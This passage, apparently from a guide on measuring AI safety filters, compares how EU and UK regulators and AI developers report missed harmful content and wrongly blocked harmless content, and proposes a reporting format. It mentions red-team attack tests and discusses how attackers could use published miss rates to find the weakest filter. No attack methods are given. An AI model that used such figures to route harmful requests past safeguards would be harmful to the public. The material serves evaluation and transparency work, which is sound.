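The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) contains those templates, which have applied since July 2025. Providers must report accuracy, precision and recall for each classifier and explain their choice of indicators. The miss rate can be calculated from recall, but precision isn't the false-block rate. The templates list the miss rate and false-positive rate only as examples of what providers might add in a free-text field. That field is also for reporting differences between demographic groups "where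 possible".

The templates require some figures for each category of harm, but not error figures. A platform has to count the restrictions it imposed on its own initiative under headings such as self-harm, with separate lines for suicide and eating disorders. It doesn't have to estimate how much self-harm content it missed. If the example service had filled in the template for its original filter, it would have reported an accuracy of 99.49%, a precision of 15.1% and a recall of 89%. Readers couldn't have told from those figures that the filter missed every weapons request.

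The instructions also specify all three measures "for automatically removed content". Taken literally, this makes recall impossible to calculate, because missed content was not removed. Accuracy on removed items would equal precision.

### What the platforms reported

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the first reports in the new format, which eight large social media platforms published for the second half of 2025. The platforms' figures are more informative together than separately. If accuracy A, precision P and recall R all describe one set of items, a reader can work out the false-block rate:

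true positives as a share of all items: t = (1 − A) / ((1 − P)/P + (1 − R)/R)

share of items that broke the rules = t / R

false-block rate = t × (1 − P)/P / (1 − share that broke the rules)

The last two columns below apply these formulas to the figures that Trujillo and colleagues collected.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share that broke the rules | Implied false-block rate |
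|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube (user content) | 98.92% | 86.35% | 0.15% | 1.1% | 0.0003% |
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | At most about 1% | At most about 0.02% |
| X | 98.84% | 99.80% | 98.65% | 75% | 0.6% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% | Over 40% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | No possible value | No possible value |

A filter that blocked nothing would also have been 98.92% accurate on YouTube's figures. Such a low recall may come from an unusual definition of the measure rather than a failed filter, but the accuracy would look excellent either way. YouTube reported a separate recall of 99.96% for advertisements, and a single company-wide average would have hidden this large difference.

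X and TikTok seem to have measured their classifiers on items that mostly broke the rules, so the items can't have been a random sample of posts. If they came from content that someone had already flagged, the high recall figures don't account for harm that nobody noticed. Snapchat's accuracy, precision and recall figures can't all describe the same items, because a classifier with 94% precision and 95% recall must be at least about 89% accurate. Any of these platforms may have reported overall figures that average several classifiers, which could explain the results but would mean that the formulas don't apply and readers can't calculate the false-block rate.

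The breakdown by language was incomplete. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages, and X covered seven. TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat reported by country instead, and Snapchat explained that it doesn't generally track the language of content. Country figures are a poor substitute because people in one country may write in several languages. Pinterest gave no breakdown. Trujillo and colleagues describe LinkedIn inconsistently, once as covering 22 languages and once as reporting by country.

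### The AI Act, child-abuse detection and Ofcom

The EU's AI Act has stronger wording on groups, but its accuracy provisions cover only "high-risk" systems, meaning AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and in listed uses such as hiring, detecting cheating in exams and predicting criminal offences. A general chat filter isn't on the list. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the provider must state that level and the metrics used in its instructions to deployers. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe performance for specific groups where appropriate. The provider chooses the metrics, so it could report overall accuracy without giving either error rate. Lawmakers originally set August 2026 as the start date for the listed uses, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, so a provider should check which date applies to its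 system.

A temporary EU regulation from 2021 allowed email and messaging providers to scan private communications for child sexual abuse material. An extension kept it in force until 3 April 2026, and a provider that wants to rely on it would need to check whether lawmakers have renewed it since. Unusually, the regulation required providers to publish the number and ratio of false positives for each technology they used. They also had to keep errors as low as possible, but they didn't have to report a miss rate or results for different groups of users.

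The Commission reviewed the providers' reports in 2023 and found the data too fragmented to support firm conclusions about whether the scanning was proportionate. Providers had measured errors differently. A rate based on successful appeals, for instance, can't be compared with one from a labelled sample. The EU later introduced a standard reporting form, but it makes error rates comparable only if providers also use the same denominator.

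Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, recommends in its codes of practice that some services use hash matching, which compares uploaded images with digital fingerprints of known abuse material. The service should set the technology to strike "an appropriate balance between precision and recall", review that balance at least every six months, and have people check a suitable proportion of the matches. In June 2025, Ofcom proposed similar criteria for technology that detects other harms, including new material that has no fingerprint yet. UK law requires Ofcom to consider the accuracy, effectiveness and lack of bias of such tools before recommending them. Ofcom lets each service decide what balance is appropriate and doesn't require it to publish the results.

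| Rules | Misses | False blocks | By harm category | By group | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA | Recall | Precision | No | By language for very large platforms; demographic groups where possible | None, disclosure only |
| AI Act (high-risk systems) | Provider chooses the metric | Provider chooses the metric | No | Where appropriate | "Appropriate" accuracy, no number |
| Temporary rules on abuse detection | No | Number and ratio | Covers child abuse only | No | As few errors as possible, no number |
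| Ofcom's criteria | Recall | Precision | By the type of content the tool detects | Bias considered, no set breakdown | "Appropriate balance", no number |

A deployer could comply with any of these rules and still have a filter that fails completely in one category. The deployer therefore has to take its limits from its own requirement table or from a contract with its customers.

### What AI developers publish

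Anthropic comes closest to reporting both errors. It reports that Claude Opus 4.8 responded harmlessly to 97.98% (± 0.11 points) of harmful requests and refused 0.36% (± 0.04) of benign ones. The benign requests concern sensitive subjects, so the refusal rate measures false blocks on a hard test set rather than on everyday traffic. Both rates are for the model without Anthropic's separate safeguards.

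Anthropic doesn't give the number of prompts in these two tests. If the ±0.11-point interval for harmful requests is an ordinary 95% interval for independent responses, the test had about 63,000 responses. The test for Opus 4.6 had 6,000 prompts, so prompts were probably repeated or translated to get many of these responses. If so, the true uncertainty is larger than ±0.11 points.

These results don't list most of the 16 policy areas separately. Child safety is an exception, with 99.90% harmless responses and 0.45% benign refusals for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.7 refused 0.00% of the benign child-safety requests, with no interval given. Without the number of requests, readers can't tell whether zero refusals rule out a true rate of 1% or only one of 10%. Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.1 gives a benign refusal rate of 0.08% ± 0.09 percentage points, a range that includes impossible negative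 rates. The exact bounds used for the example filter never fall below zero, and they give a range even when there are no refusals.

The summaries on Anthropic's Transparency Hub are shorter but sometimes more useful, because they include sample sizes. For Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic (2026) reports a test with 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones. The model responded safely to every harmful request and refused one legitimate request (0.33%). From these counts, readers can calculate 95% upper confidence bounds of 1.0% for the miss rate and about 1.6% for the false-block rate.

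Another test ran 61 harmful coding requests and 61 permitted ones ten times each. Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of the harmful requests and helped with 98.9% of the permitted ones. The margin of error for the refusal rate would be about 3 points if all 610 harmful runs were independent, but about 9 points if the model always did the same thing with the same request, because there would then be only 61 independent results. A report should therefore give the number of different requests as well as the number of runs.

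OpenAI gives more detail about categories but less about false blocks. The category table in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses a measure called "not_unsafe", the share of answers that don't break the relevant policy, which is equivalent to one minus the miss rate. OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic, because it built the test from cases that its earlier models handled badly and ran it without the safeguards around the model.

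OpenAI also forecasts how often violations will occur after release. It takes past ChatGPT conversations, has the new model rewrite the last answer, and labels the results automatically. For harassment, it expects about 8.6 violations per 100,000 conversation turns. This gives the public an estimate of how much harmful output to expect, but it isn't a miss rate, because the denominator includes harmless conversations. The example service misses 35 harassment messages in a million, or 3.5 per 100,000. That rate would be the same whether the service missed 5% of 700 harassment messages or 50% of 70.

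OpenAI checked its forecasts by simulating an earlier model and comparing the results with real traffic. The typical error was a factor of 1.2. OpenAI also tests whether changes between models are statistically significant, but it uses a lenient 10% level and doesn't correct for the number of categories. With ten independent categories and no real changes, at least one would appear significant up to 65% of the time. OpenAI found two significant changes. Forbidden sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns, and bad mental health responses fell from 0.03% to 0.02%.

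The same card describes cybersecurity safeguards that block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on previous models. OpenAI acknowledges that these safeguards also inconvenience harmless users. A customer can't tell whether the change was worth it without knowing how much of the extra blocked activity was harmless.

Artificial Analysis tested each guardrail model on 7,232 prompts from three datasets. Its comparison leads with average F1 but also covers both types of error. The average gives a dataset of 450 prompts the same weight as one of 5,083, and the comparison includes no confidence intervals. The smallest dataset has 250 safe prompts, so a specificity of 90% has a margin of error of almost 4 points, and small differences there are not a good reason to choose one model over another. Some models used their developer's own list of harms, while others received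 a policy that Artificial Analysis had written, so some apparent errors may reflect different definitions of harm.

| Publication | Misses | False blocks | Denominators | Sample size | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4.8 card | Yes | Yes | Harmful requests; benign requests on sensitive subjects | Not given | Yes, but not for zero |
| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 summary | Yes | Yes | The same, for selected subjects | Yes | No |
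| OpenAI, category table | Yes | No | Deliberately hard conversations | Not given | No |
| OpenAI, forecast | Violations only | No | All conversation turns | Not given | Significance test and typical error |
| Artificial Analysis | Yes | Yes | Unsafe prompts; safe prompts | Yes | No |

### A one-page report for the example service

A deployer can combine the best parts of these formats on one page. The version below covers the example service after its repairs. The service has also just started to support Hindi and has few Hindi test examples.

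| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Filter and main model together; policy of 1 October 2026; text only |
| Period and traffic | November 2026; 1,000,000 messages a day, about 0.1% of them harmful |
| Coverage | Every answered message passed through the filter, on all routes |
| Labels | Two people per item, with a specialist for disputes; no verdict depends on the disputed items |
| Attack test for weapons | 500 hours, 12 independent testers; the best strategy got usable answers to one of ten forbidden questions |
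| Changes since the last report | New weapons classifier; Hindi added |
| Confidence | 99% for weapons and 95% for the rest, for each bound separately |

| Error | Limit | Evidence | Rate | Lower and upper bounds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment missed | 10% | 16 of 300 | 5.3% | 3.4–8.0% | Met |
| Self-harm missed | 5% | 8 of 400 | 2.0% | 1.0–3.6% | Met |
| Self-harm missed, Hindi | 5% | 2 of 60 | 3.3% | 0.6–10.1% | Not enough evidence |
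| Weapons missed | 2% | 1 of 330 written by specialists, 0 of 30 live | 0.3% | 0.0–1.8% | Met |
| Harmless messages blocked as harassment | 0.4% | 328 of 400 sampled blocks were harmless; 3,662 blocks a day | 0.30% | 0.29–0.31% | Met |
| Harmless messages flagged as self-harm | 1% | 387 of 400 sampled flags were harmless; 7,738 flags a day | 0.75% | 0.74–0.76% | Met |
| Harmless messages blocked as weapons | 0.1% | 370 of 400 sampled blocks were harmless; 648 blocks a day | 0.060% | 0.058–0.062% | Met |
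| Legitimate questions about pathogens, toxins and explosives blocked | 10% | 30 of 500 | 6% | 4–9% | Met |
| All wrongful refusals | 0.5% | Harassment and weapons samples combined | 0.36% | 0.35–0.37% | Met |

The counts matter more than the verdicts because readers can use them to recalculate the results for a stricter limit or a different confidence level. Each language needs its own line, as the Hindi row shows. The measured rate for Hindi is 3.3%, which is below the limit, but with only 60 examples the true rate could still be twice the limit. The page leaves out overall accuracy and F1.

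### Whether publishing miss rates helps attackers

The main objection to this format is that attackers could use the miss rates for each category to choose a target. Someone who wants weapons instructions could pick the service with the highest miss rate for weapons. Without the published rates, they could still find the weakest service by testing each one, but that takes time and may get their accounts suspended.

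How much a published error rate would help an attacker depends on the rate. If a filter misses 2% of weapons requests, an attacker who knows that number still doesn't know which wording gets through. If the filter misses all of them, any wording works, and publishing the rate encourages attackers to try. But a total failure is also easy to find by accident, and it is the failure customers and regulators most need to know about. Anthropic disclosed that Mythos Preview failed on more than a quarter of harmful requests about illegal substances, but did not publish the prompts that succeeded.

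One answer is to give the full figures only to auditors. The DSA already requires very large platforms to have an independent audit every year, and the European Commission explains that they must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it. Approved researchers can also apply for access to internal data. But the public has to trust an auditor the company pays.

Publishing a range is a weaker protection. An attacker learns less from "at most 2%" than from "0.3%", and customers can still see that the service met its limit. But a service that fails its limit has to report either the failure or a range too wide to be informative.

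Delaying publication is more useful when there is something to fix. DSA reports can appear up to two months after a six-month period ends, so some of their data can be eight months old. By then a company may have fixed the fault. The delay needs a time limit, or a company could keep a failure secret indefinitely by not fixing it. Security researchers often give software makers 90 days before publishing a vulnerability, and a similar deadline would work here.

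None of these arguments justifies hiding false-block rates. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning that a service blocks 6% of legitimate questions about toxins, but a toxicologist choosing a service needs that figure. Services can also reasonably publish their miss rates for harassment and self-harm in full, because few people search systematically for a way past those filters.

For weapons, the example service should publish the limit, the confidence level, the number of examples and whether it passed, and give its auditor the error count and bounds. If it fails, it should tell the auditor immediately and the public as soon as it has fixed the problem or after 90 days, whichever comes first.
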